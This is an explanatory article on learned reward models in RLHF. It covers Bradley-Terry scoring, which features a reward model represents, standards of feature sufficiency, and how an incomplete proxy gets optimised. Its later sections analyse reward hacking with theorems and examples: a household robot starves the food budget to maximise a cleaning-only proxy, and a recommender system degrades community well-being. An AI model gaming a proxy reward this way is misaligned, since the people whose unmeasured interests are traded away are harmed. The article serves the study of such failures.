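# Which features of a task must a learned reward model represent?

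## What is a reward model, and what counts as a feature of a task?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's behaviour, such as the path of a robot arm or a chatbot's answer. The score predicts how a person, the evaluator, would judge that behaviour. Developers then train the system to earn high scores, using the reward model in place of the evaluator because training takes more hours than a person could supervise. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time.

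Reward models are useful because for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to take a robot's sensor readings as its input. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The first assumption depends on which features the model represents. For example, a model can score spilled coffee correctly only if it computes something that varies with spilling and gives it about the same weight as the evaluator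 does.

### From comparisons to scores

Most later work follows the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, who used one neural network for the reward model and another for the policy, which chooses the system's actions. While the policy acted in a simulated environment, a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. At the same time, one training process fitted the reward model to all the answers so far, and another adjusted the policy to raise the predicted reward. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair, and the experiments with real people required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback, where a bit is the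 most that one choice between two clips can convey.

An answer such as "the left clip is better" contains no number, and a reward model has to output one. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two behaviours. Then

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other. Chess Elo ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

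If a reward model scores a robot's route A at 5.7 and route B at 4.7, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the evaluator picks A. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that minimise the total penalty over all comparisons.

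The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 105.7 and 104.7 would also give 0.73. A score of 5.7 therefore has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. A larger difference gives a higher probability, such as 0.88 for a difference of 2, so the spread of the scores encodes how consistently the evaluator chooses.

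The formula is an idealisation. It assumes that the evaluator's choices depend on a single number for each behaviour, and that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the numbers grows. But people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 0.73 above to 0.71.

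### Optimising a policy against the score

The same steps apply to text, where the policy is a language model and the behaviour is what it writes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learned to predict the log odds of those choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

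Developers rarely maximise the score alone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty, which is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and a reference policy. This divergence measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The penalty slows this drift but does not correct the scores. Optimisation also produces behaviour unlike what people compared, so an aspect of the task that hardly varied in the training pairs may vary a lot later.

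### Features, weights and two examples

A feature is an aspect of behaviour or its outcome that can vary and that someone can measure. The simplest reward models start from a list of features and learn one weight for each:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ₁ to φₖ are the feature values and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used this form for a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. A simplified version of that scene has four features: the angle of the cup and its distances to a laptop, a person, and an apple that is irrelevant to the task. Cup angle is measured as uprightness, which is 1 for a vertical cup and about 0.95 for a tilt of 18 degrees. The weights and routes below are invented for illustration, and each feature is averaged along the route.

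| Feature | Weight | Route A | Route B | Contribution to r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness of cup | 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.2 |
| Distance to laptop (m) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| Distance to person (m) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Distance to apple (m) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Route A totals 5.7 and route B totals 4.7, as in the earlier calculation. Route A tilts the cup a little, but it scores higher because it stays well away from the laptop.

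With a linear reward, fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two options. If the evaluator picks A, a training step changes each weight in proportion to that feature's difference multiplied by the probability the model gave B (0.27). At a step size of 1, the laptop weight rises by 0.13, and the apple weight falls from 0 to −0.13 because route A happened to pass closer to the apple. After this one comparison, the model gives a small bonus for flying near the apple. Other comparisons, in which the better route lies farther from the apple, are needed to raise the weight back toward zero.

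A linear reward model restricts how features combine, but each feature can be computed in any way. A complicated vision system may compute the distance to the laptop, and a designer who thinks that two metres is no better than one can cap that feature at one metre. The formula cannot make one feature's importance depend on another feature. If tilting the cup matters only when the cup is above the laptop, the list needs another feature that combines the two.

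The other example is a chatbot's answer to a factual question, with three features: whether the answer is correct, how long it is, and whether it includes citations. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was both correct and many times longer, so the choice is equally consistent with valuing correctness or valuing length.

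Developers could have a person or another model grade such features against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A reward model built from a language model usually has no such list. Its developers take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. A model's representation is the set of quantities it computes from its input and uses to produce its score. For a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, the last layer of the representation consists of 4,096 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. This is the same formula as the robot's, but none of the 4,096 numbers is labeled. Correctness may correspond to some pattern across many of them, or they may not represent it at all.

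### Three claims inside the word "represent"

Saying that a feature is part of the representation can mean several things. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that the human evaluator has a representation too. The evaluator judges a scene by what matters for the task, while the robot interprets the resulting choices as if they were based on its own representation. So one possible meaning is that the evaluator cares about the feature, and changing it alone would change their judgement.

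Another claim is that the model contains information about the feature, meaning that someone could work out the feature's value from the model's internal numbers. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from those numbers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose an exact version of this claim in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A feature is linearly represented at a given place in a given model, over a given distribution of inputs, if some linear function of the numbers there recovers it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether a feature meets this definition may therefore depend on the layer and the inputs.

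The remaining claim is that the score depends on the feature, meaning that changing the feature while holding everything else fixed changes the score. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates a feature's presence with its use. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* makes them separate criteria for saying that a network represents a property.

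The coffee robot shows that one of the three claims can hold without the other two. Suppose first that the reward model's only inputs are the joint angles of the arm and the position of the laptop. The evaluator cares about the person's position, because the evaluator wants the arm to stay clear of the person, who may be standing anywhere. But the model doesn't represent that position, and the score doesn't depend on it.

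If the reward model receives camera images, a vision network that locates objects will probably locate the apple along with the rest, and a probe may recover the apple's distance to within a centimetre. But if the later layers discard that value, the score stays the same wherever the apple lies, even though the earlier layers encode its distance.

A score can also depend on a feature that the evaluator does not care about and whose value cannot be recovered from the model, though this takes a more unusual design. Suppose a sensor replaces the camera and reports the distance from the cup to the nearest object, whatever that object is, and the reward rises with this distance. Moving the apple until it is the nearest object lowers the score, although the evaluator has no interest in apples. Yet the sensor reading does not reveal the apple's distance, since a reading of 20 centimetres may come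 from the laptop, with the apple anywhere beyond that distance. The reading does carry some information about the apple, because it rules out an apple at 10 centimetres, and a score could not respond to a feature that left no trace in the model. But that information does not support the more useful claim that the feature's value can be recovered within a reasonable tolerance.

A problem arises when a probe finds a feature that the evaluator cares about but that does not affect the score. This could happen with a camera-based model trained only on routes that kept well away from people, and a successful probe would then falsely reassure its developers. Similarly, in language networks, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from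 the Inside* (2026), is that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

It is easy to make the same mistake about correctness in the chat example. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) applied a simple linear classifier to the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter chat model as it worked through mathematics problems. The classifier distinguished correct reasoning from incorrect with about 80% accuracy. This is decent evidence that a reward model built on such a network starts out with information about correctness, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the reward model's score rises for correct answers.

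Even the weighted sum that produces a reward model's score is a poor guide to what the score depends on. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two language-model reward models exactly into the contributions of their internal components, then swapped components between preferred and rejected answers to see how much the score moved. Across about 695 pairs per model, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Later components depend on earlier ones, so changing a component can move the score by more or less than the change in its own term. This is a single-author preprint on two models, and it concerns components rather than features, but it is still a good reason to define dependence by how the score responds when something is changed.

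The distinction matters because each problem needs a different repair. If the model has no input for the person's location, more comparisons cannot help, and the robot needs another sensor. If the model has the person's distance as an input but doesn't use it, comparisons between routes that differ in that distance may be enough for the model to learn its weight. If the score depends on the apple, the model needs comparisons in which the apple's distance varies independently of everything the evaluator cares about.

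The score can be wrong even when a feature passes all three tests. Glare may lead the vision network to place the laptop 30 centimetres too far away on one particular route. Harding treats the possibility of such errors as a further criterion of representation, because it helps to explain failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees, because a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success. The objection has some force for reward models. If a network halves every distance to the laptop, doubling the weight on that distance corrects the score. But a weight with the wrong sign ruins the score however accurate the measurement, since the robot is then rewarded for brushing past the person. The evaluator needs judgement and score to agree, and how closely, and over which behaviours, depends on the formal standard of sufficiency one adopts.

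## When does a reward model have enough features?

Whether a reward model has enough features depends on its purpose. Under the prediction standard, the features must contain everything needed to work out the evaluator's judgement of any behaviour under consideration. Under the optimisation standard, they need only support a score that ranks the same policy first as the evaluator's own criteria do.

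The features meet the prediction standard if there is a function g such that r*(b) = g(φ(b)) for every behaviour b, where r*(b) is the evaluator's true reward for b and φ(b) is the list of b's feature values. Equivalently, no two behaviours have the same feature values but different true rewards, so a single such pair shows that the list is incomplete. For example, the coffee robot's list is incomplete if two routes have the same cup angle and the same distances, but the evaluator consistently prefers one of them.

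The features meet the optimisation standard if, for some g, the policy with the highest expected g(φ(b)) also has the highest expected r*(b). Features that meet the prediction standard also meet this one, because g can reproduce the true reward, but features can meet the optimisation standard without meeting the prediction standard.

### Features the system cannot affect

Suppose the evaluator rates everything 1.5 points higher on sunny days. In the coffee example, route A scored 5.7 and route B scored 4.7. If the evaluator watches route A on a rainy day and route B on a sunny one, B scores 0.5 higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.38 that the evaluator picks A. A reward model that omits weather would still predict 0.73, so it fails the prediction standard. But the robot cannot change the weather, and route A is one point better on any given day, so a robot optimised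 against that model still takes the right route.

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves the general case. It assumes that part of the situation develops independently of the system's actions, and that the reward is the sum of a term for that part and a term for everything else. The first term then adds the same expected amount to every policy's total, so leaving it out doesn't change which policy is best.

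The assumption of a sum is essential. If the evaluator wants the window shut when it rains and open when the sun shines, the value of shutting it depends on the weather, so the reward model must represent the weather under either standard. Even when the reward model can ignore rain, the policy may need information about it, for example because rain makes the floor slippery.

Ignoring the weather while collecting comparisons may also be unsafe. If most of the careful routes happen to come from rainy days, training will reduce the weight on distance from the laptop to account for their low ratings. Comparing only routes from the same day avoids this, because the 1.5 points cancel.

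A chatbot doesn't control the user's opening question, but the question can affect how its answer is rated. An evaluator may enjoy some questions more and rate every answer to them generously. When people compare two answers to the same question, this bonus cancels out of the difference between the scores. It is less certain to cancel in a long conversation, because the chatbot's earlier answers influence what the user asks next.

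The two standards are closer together for language models than the weather example suggests. The usual objective is reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of their combined probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The features must therefore capture the reward differences between answers to the same question, not just which answer is best. A model also needs these differences to predict same-question comparisons.

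### What may be merged without loss

Reinforcement learning theorists have defined finer grades of sufficiency in their work on state abstraction. A state abstraction is a rule that treats some situations as the same. A feature list is one example, since it merges all situations with equal feature values. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a reward at each step. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds of abstraction by what they preserve, each keeping less than the one before. The table gives the results as summarised in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), which also applies three of the kinds to a small grid world.

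| What merged situations must share | Does planning with the merged situations find the best policy? | Features kept in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the results of each action | Yes | |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes | |
| The value of each action if the best behaviour follows | Yes | Colour, row, column |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Row, column |
| The best action only | Not always | Column |

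In the grid world, the agent has a position, a colour number and a counter. It can move, raise the colour number for a penalty that grows with the number, or raise the counter for a fixed penalty. Colour affects how bad one of the actions is, but that action is never the best one, so an abstraction that has to preserve only the best action and its value can leave colour out. Colour is therefore another feature that some standards require and others don't, and the agent can change it, unlike the weather. A person would need to know the colour to rate the agent's mistakes, but not to find the best policy.

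The last row of the table shows the risk of removing more features. The best action depends only on the column, but Walsh and colleagues report that an agent planning with the column alone arrives at a worse policy. A planner judges an action by the value of the situations it leads to, and merging the rows blends situations of different value. The features that determine the best action are therefore not always enough to find it.

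These results apply when situations are merged for both the policy and the reward. A reward model has to preserve the rewards, but it doesn't have to preserve the results of actions, because the policy can have richer inputs of its own.

Exact merging is also too strict for a robot with a camera, which never sees the same image twice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, make this objection to exact abstraction and study approximate versions. If a reward model's score is within 0.1 of the true reward for every possible behaviour, the behaviour with the highest score is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the score may be 0.1 too high for the chosen behaviour and 0.1 too low for the best. A small average error on held-out comparisons doesn't establish this bound, which requires the error to be small for every behaviour.

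### When the current state is not enough

Some judgements depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot visits two tables and serves either tea or coffee at each. The evaluator wants one table to get tea and the other coffee, and does not mind which. If the reward at each step depends only on the table and the drink, the total for tea-coffee plus the total for coffee-tea equals the total for tea-tea plus the total for coffee-coffee, because both sums contain the same four terms. So no choice of rewards can make both mixed plans score higher than both uniform ones.

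Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) include a task with this structure among their examples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. Another of their examples is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is a pair of coordinates. The coordinates do not include the direction the agent was moving when it arrived, so a reward computed from them cannot distinguish a straight path from a turn.

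Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies best. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no such reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people have in mind, so the proportions are little evidence of how common such tasks are in practice.

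Adding the relevant part of the history to the features solves the problem. If the features at the second table include the drink served at the first, the reward can favour serving the other drink. A record of the last move does the same on the grid. This goes beyond the paper, which leaves rewards that depend on history to future work and cautions that arbitrary histories are too numerous to learn from. A short summary of the past avoids much of that difficulty, but someone has to know what to include. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards used together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, but this does not help a developer whose training method needs a single number.

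A reward model can take past events into account only if its input records them. A model that scores a chatbot's complete answer can detect that the last paragraph repeats the first, but it has no information about an earlier conversation unless the developers supply it. Christiano and colleagues' procedure adds up a reward for each moment of a clip, so it can't account for what happened earlier in the clip unless the input for each moment records enough of the past.

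Adding features to a reward model cannot make every task expressible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward on behaviour can rank one above the other, because they behave identically. An evaluator who objects to what a system would do in circumstances that never arise is judging the policy itself, and must either inspect the policy or create those circumstances.

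In small, fully known environments, we can test mechanically whether the state contains enough information. The total reward a policy earns is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual states and actions, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits them. Requiring acceptable policies to earn more than the others therefore gives a set of linear inequalities. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward satisfying these inequalities or determines that none exists. They also prove that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments separately, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them. Checking a feature list in one kitchen therefore doesn't show that it will work in another.

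### Matching the evaluator's own representation

Both standards start from the evaluator's judgements. Bobu and colleagues start from the evaluator's representation and ask how well the robot's can reproduce it. They want a robot's representation to satisfy four conditions:

1. It captures every aspect of the task that matters to the person.
2. It leaves out irrelevant aspects.
3. The person's representation is easy to recover from it, so that teaching takes little time and effort.
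4. People can interpret it.

They combine these into a measure of alignment, ψ, between the robot's representation φ_R and the human's φ_H:

ψ = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

Here s is a sequence of states of the world, which neither the robot nor the person sees directly. The robot's sensors record o_R, and the person perceives o_H. Both are histories of observations, so the formalism can express the tea and coffee problem. The matrix F translates the robot's features into estimates of the human's, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared errors in those estimates. The sum runs over all state sequences, and the minimum means that the robot's representation is judged by the best available translation. The number of dimensions in that representation is dim(Φ_R), and λ is the penalty for each dimension.

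The error term covers the first condition and the penalty per dimension covers the second. The third is why F is restricted to linear maps. A flexible network might recover the laptop's distance from raw pixels, but fitting it would take many labelled examples, whereas a linear map has few parameters and needs fewer. No term covers the fourth condition. Bobu and colleagues argue that it follows almost automatically, since a robot with a good translation can show people examples labelled in their own terms.

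If the human representation consists of cup angle, laptop distance and person distance, a robot that measures the same three things in other units has zero error, because F can convert the units. Adding the distance to the apple to the robot's features leaves the error at zero and lowers ψ by λ. When the true reward is a weighted sum of the human features, zero error also guarantees that some weighted sum of the robot's features equals the true reward.

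However, a single task does not require perfect recovery. A robot whose only feature is the evaluator's true reward meets the prediction standard exactly, but its ψ is low because a linear map cannot in general recover three separate human features from one number. Recovering all three is useful if the evaluator's priorities may change. After the evaluator buys a waterproof laptop, the robot with three features needs only new weights, while the robot with one has to start again. Bobu and colleagues extend the formalism to several tasks, where the human representation covers whatever matters across all of them. For a single task, though, ψ can be low even when a model has enough features.

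The squared error is a more serious weakness, because it weights features by how much they vary rather than how much they matter. Suppose the cup spills in one situation out of a thousand and the robot's features carry no information about it. The best guess is then the average, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.001. Leaving out the distance to the person, which has a standard deviation of half a metre, gives an error of 0.25. By this measure the distance is 250 times as important as the spill. But if the evaluator subtracts 100 points for a spill and adds one point per metre of distance, the squared errors in the reward are 10 for the spill and 0.25 for the distance. Recording the distance in centimetres would also multiply its contribution to ψ by 10,000 without changing what the evaluator wants.

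Multiplying each error by the evaluator's weight for that feature would fix this, but reward learning is supposed to find those weights. Bobu and colleagues say they chose squared distance to simplify the explanation and that other metrics may work. One experiment they review did measure error in the rewards built on each representation. Rewards built on features that a person had taught one at a time had about a third of the error of rewards built on raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy.

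The penalty per dimension also only roughly limits irrelevant features, since one number can combine several things. For example, the nearest-object sensor has only one dimension, but the apple still affects it.

The biggest practical obstacle is that φ_H can't be observed directly, and Bobu and colleagues offer no method for solving their equation. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoid needing φ_H by comparing similarities. For any three videos, a representation determines which of two is closer to the third. Two representations match to the extent that they produce the same results, regardless of their units. The person ranks the videos by preference, so a feature counts only to the extent that it affects those preferences. With 150 such rankings, a simulated robot learned to push objects to a goal around a forbidden zone as successfully as one trained on the true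 reward. A simulated human computed the rankings from that reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people's rankings would work as well.

### Which features people use

Some of the best evidence on what people's own representations of a task contain comes from Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They propose that a person planning a route considers only some of the obstacles, and chooses which ones by a trade-off:

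value of a representation = utility of the resulting plan − number of obstacles considered

Like ψ, this formula weighs a benefit against a penalty for size. But here the benefit is how well the plan works in the real maze, so an inaccuracy that does not affect the plan does not reduce the benefit. The formula is close to the optimisation standard, with an added limit on attention.

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes, all with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted which obstacles they reported noticing. Because people may just notice whatever lies near their path, Ho and colleagues designed further mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one, such as an obstacle blocking an apparent shortcut. They then showed 78 people two possible obstacle positions and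 asked which had been in the maze. The formula also predicted accuracy on this test, and it predicted which obstacles people chose to uncover when they had to reveal them one at a time with the mouse.

Two control groups help rule out other explanations. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, and so made the same moves without planning them. The control groups' memories did not fully account for what the planners remembered. Ho and colleagues also compared the formula with ten alternatives, including distance to the path and standard search methods. Removing the formula from the combined statistical model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit on every measure.

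The study left open how people find a good simplification without first considering everything. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people build the simplification as they go. In this account, imagining the next few steps directs their gaze, and they add an object to the representation when they see that it will matter. The paper's model encodes only a small subset of the objects and still makes useful predictions.

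If evaluators simplify in the same way, their judgements will depend on the features they noticed, which may not include everything they care about. For example, a long detour looks wasteful to someone who has not seen that the short corridor is blocked. A reward model that predicts this person's ratings well will penalise sensible detours, so its developers have to decide whether to predict the ratings or the judgement the person would make if they knew the corridor was blocked.

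These findings about planners may not apply to evaluators, though. The planners chose their own routes, and an evaluator who watches a finished route may be more like the participants who followed crumbs, whose memories were different. The experiments also tested only which obstacles people took into account. In the model, a simplified representation can omit an obstacle but never changes the goal or the penalty for each step. The experiments are therefore evidence about which causes and effects people consider, but only indirect evidence about which outcomes they value.

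Even so, they give a reason to distrust a feature list drawn from a few scenes. People used different obstacles in different mazes, so a fixed list has to cover everything that matters in any of them. Walsh and colleagues took the same precaution when transferring features to new tasks, keeping any feature that was relevant in at least one sampled task. Their guarantee holds only when the sample is large, and they acknowledge that the list can miss a feature the best policy needs if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

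## What happens when a feature that matters is left out?

If a reward model leaves out a feature, its score stays the same however bad that feature becomes. This does no harm when the system cannot affect the feature, as with the weather. But a system that can raise its score by making the missing feature worse will tend to do so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the resulting loss eventually exceeds everything the system has gained.

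### Trading away what the proxy leaves out

Their model describes the world by L features, called attributes, and the evaluator's utility U rises with every attribute. The possible states s are those where C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute k has a minimum value b_k. The proxy reward rises with J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the others. A robot then moves the world through possible states until the proxy reward reaches its maximum. If there is no maximum, the proxy reward keeps rising.

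Suppose a household robot has ten units of money to spend each week. It spends *a* units on cleaning supplies and *b* on food, so *a* + *b* is at most 10. The household already has one unit of each, and its utility is ln(1 + *a*) + ln(1 + *b*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*, the spending on cleaning supplies.

| Cleaning supplies (a) | Food (b) | Proxy reward | Utility |
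|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.77 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 3.30 |
| 9.47 | 0.53 | 9.47 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.40 |

The robot first spends the four units of money that are unspent at the start, which helps the household without reducing the amount of food. After (7, 3), it can buy more supplies only by buying less food. Utility then falls, returning to its starting level when a reaches about 9.5 and ending lower still. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when utility starts to fall.

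By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the world settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose the robot had stopped with half a unit of food. It could still have raised the proxy reward by cutting food slightly and spending the money on supplies, so it would not have stopped there. The same exchange is available whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum. The robot needs no aversion to food to do this, because cutting food frees money for supplies.

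An attribute can reach its floor without disaster. In the example, the floor is zero and the household's utility falls from 2.77 to 2.40. But if the robot can also sell food the household already has, b can be negative. At b = −0.99, the household has a hundredth of a unit of food left, a is 10.99, and utility is −2.12. As b approaches −1, utility falls without limit.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition for losses of this kind. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for any u, however low, a sufficiently low floor on one unmentioned attribute guarantees that utility eventually falls to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy mentions and whatever route the robot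 takes. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy and one route.

The proof uses the same exchange as before. Compactness ensures that, among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the robot can get a higher proxy reward by lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one. The states with the highest proxy rewards therefore all have utility below u, and a robot that keeps increasing its proxy reward ends up in one of them.

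The condition can fail when returns do not diminish. If the household's utility were simply a + b, the robot could exchange food for supplies indefinitely and utility would stay at 10. If it were a + 2b, a proxy that counted only food would be safe, and one that counted only supplies would be ruinous. What dooms every incomplete proxy is that each attribute becomes less worth buying as the robot accumulates it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. They prove that the compactness condition holds if:

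- each sensitivity never increases as its attribute grows, and tends to zero
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute
- ∂C/∂sᵢ always stays above some positive number

They also simulate a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The designers put only ad revenue and quality of engagement in the proxy. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

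These theorems describe what happens in the limit of optimisation, not how soon the harm begins. In the household example, the household remains better off than it was at the start until the proxy reaches 9.47 out of 10. The highest possible utility is 3.58, at (5, 5), and stopping at (7, 3) gives 97% of it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about misspecified rewards in general. Under their conditions, a very capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. They also argue that a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to specify a safe reward. One way to limit optimisation is to penalise divergence from a reference policy, as developers of language models already do,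 but someone still has to guess the point at which further optimisation starts to reduce utility.

Worst-case theorems can also make ordinary mistakes look more dangerous than they are. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. According to the paper, though, the proxy in the proof is not very natural, and the most natural proxies that meet a strict enough condition would probably be well aligned.

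### When an omission is harmless

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that one scores strictly higher on the proxy and the other scores strictly higher on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

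Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Unequal proxy scores differ by at least one point, and the kitchen is worth only one point, so the outcome with the higher proxy score is never worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. An omission is therefore harmless in this sense if the omitted features are together worth no more than the smallest difference between unequal proxy scores.

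An unhackable proxy can still lead to a suboptimal result. The robot that earns nothing for cleaning the kitchen may leave it dirty, and the owner then gets two points instead of three. That proxy fails the optimisation standard, but raising the proxy score never lowers the owner's score.

The guarantee also depends on the robot choosing a definite set of rooms. Suppose it can act at random instead. One policy cleans only the attic with a probability of 10% and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that omits the kitchen gives the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, but their values to the owner are 0.1 and 1. When differences in the proxy can be arbitrarily small, anything omitted can outweigh them. In the household example, amounts of money also allow arbitrarily small differences.

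Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite Markov decision process where the system may use any stochastic policy, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The result still holds when the system is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. If the system instead chooses from a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward and does not treat all the policies as equal, but this does not show which features a designer can safely omit.

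Skalse and colleagues' result applies more widely than that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which relies on trade-offs eventually becoming bad ones, but it establishes less. A proxy is hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, and optimisation may never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only mistake is to undervalue some complicated behaviour that a system would never discover in training.

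*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking that uses a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. If the household's starting point of (3, 3) is the base policy, hacking begins when *a* passes 9.47, since everything up to then is an improvement on the starting point. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know before deployment, although it counts a large missed opportunity as acceptable.

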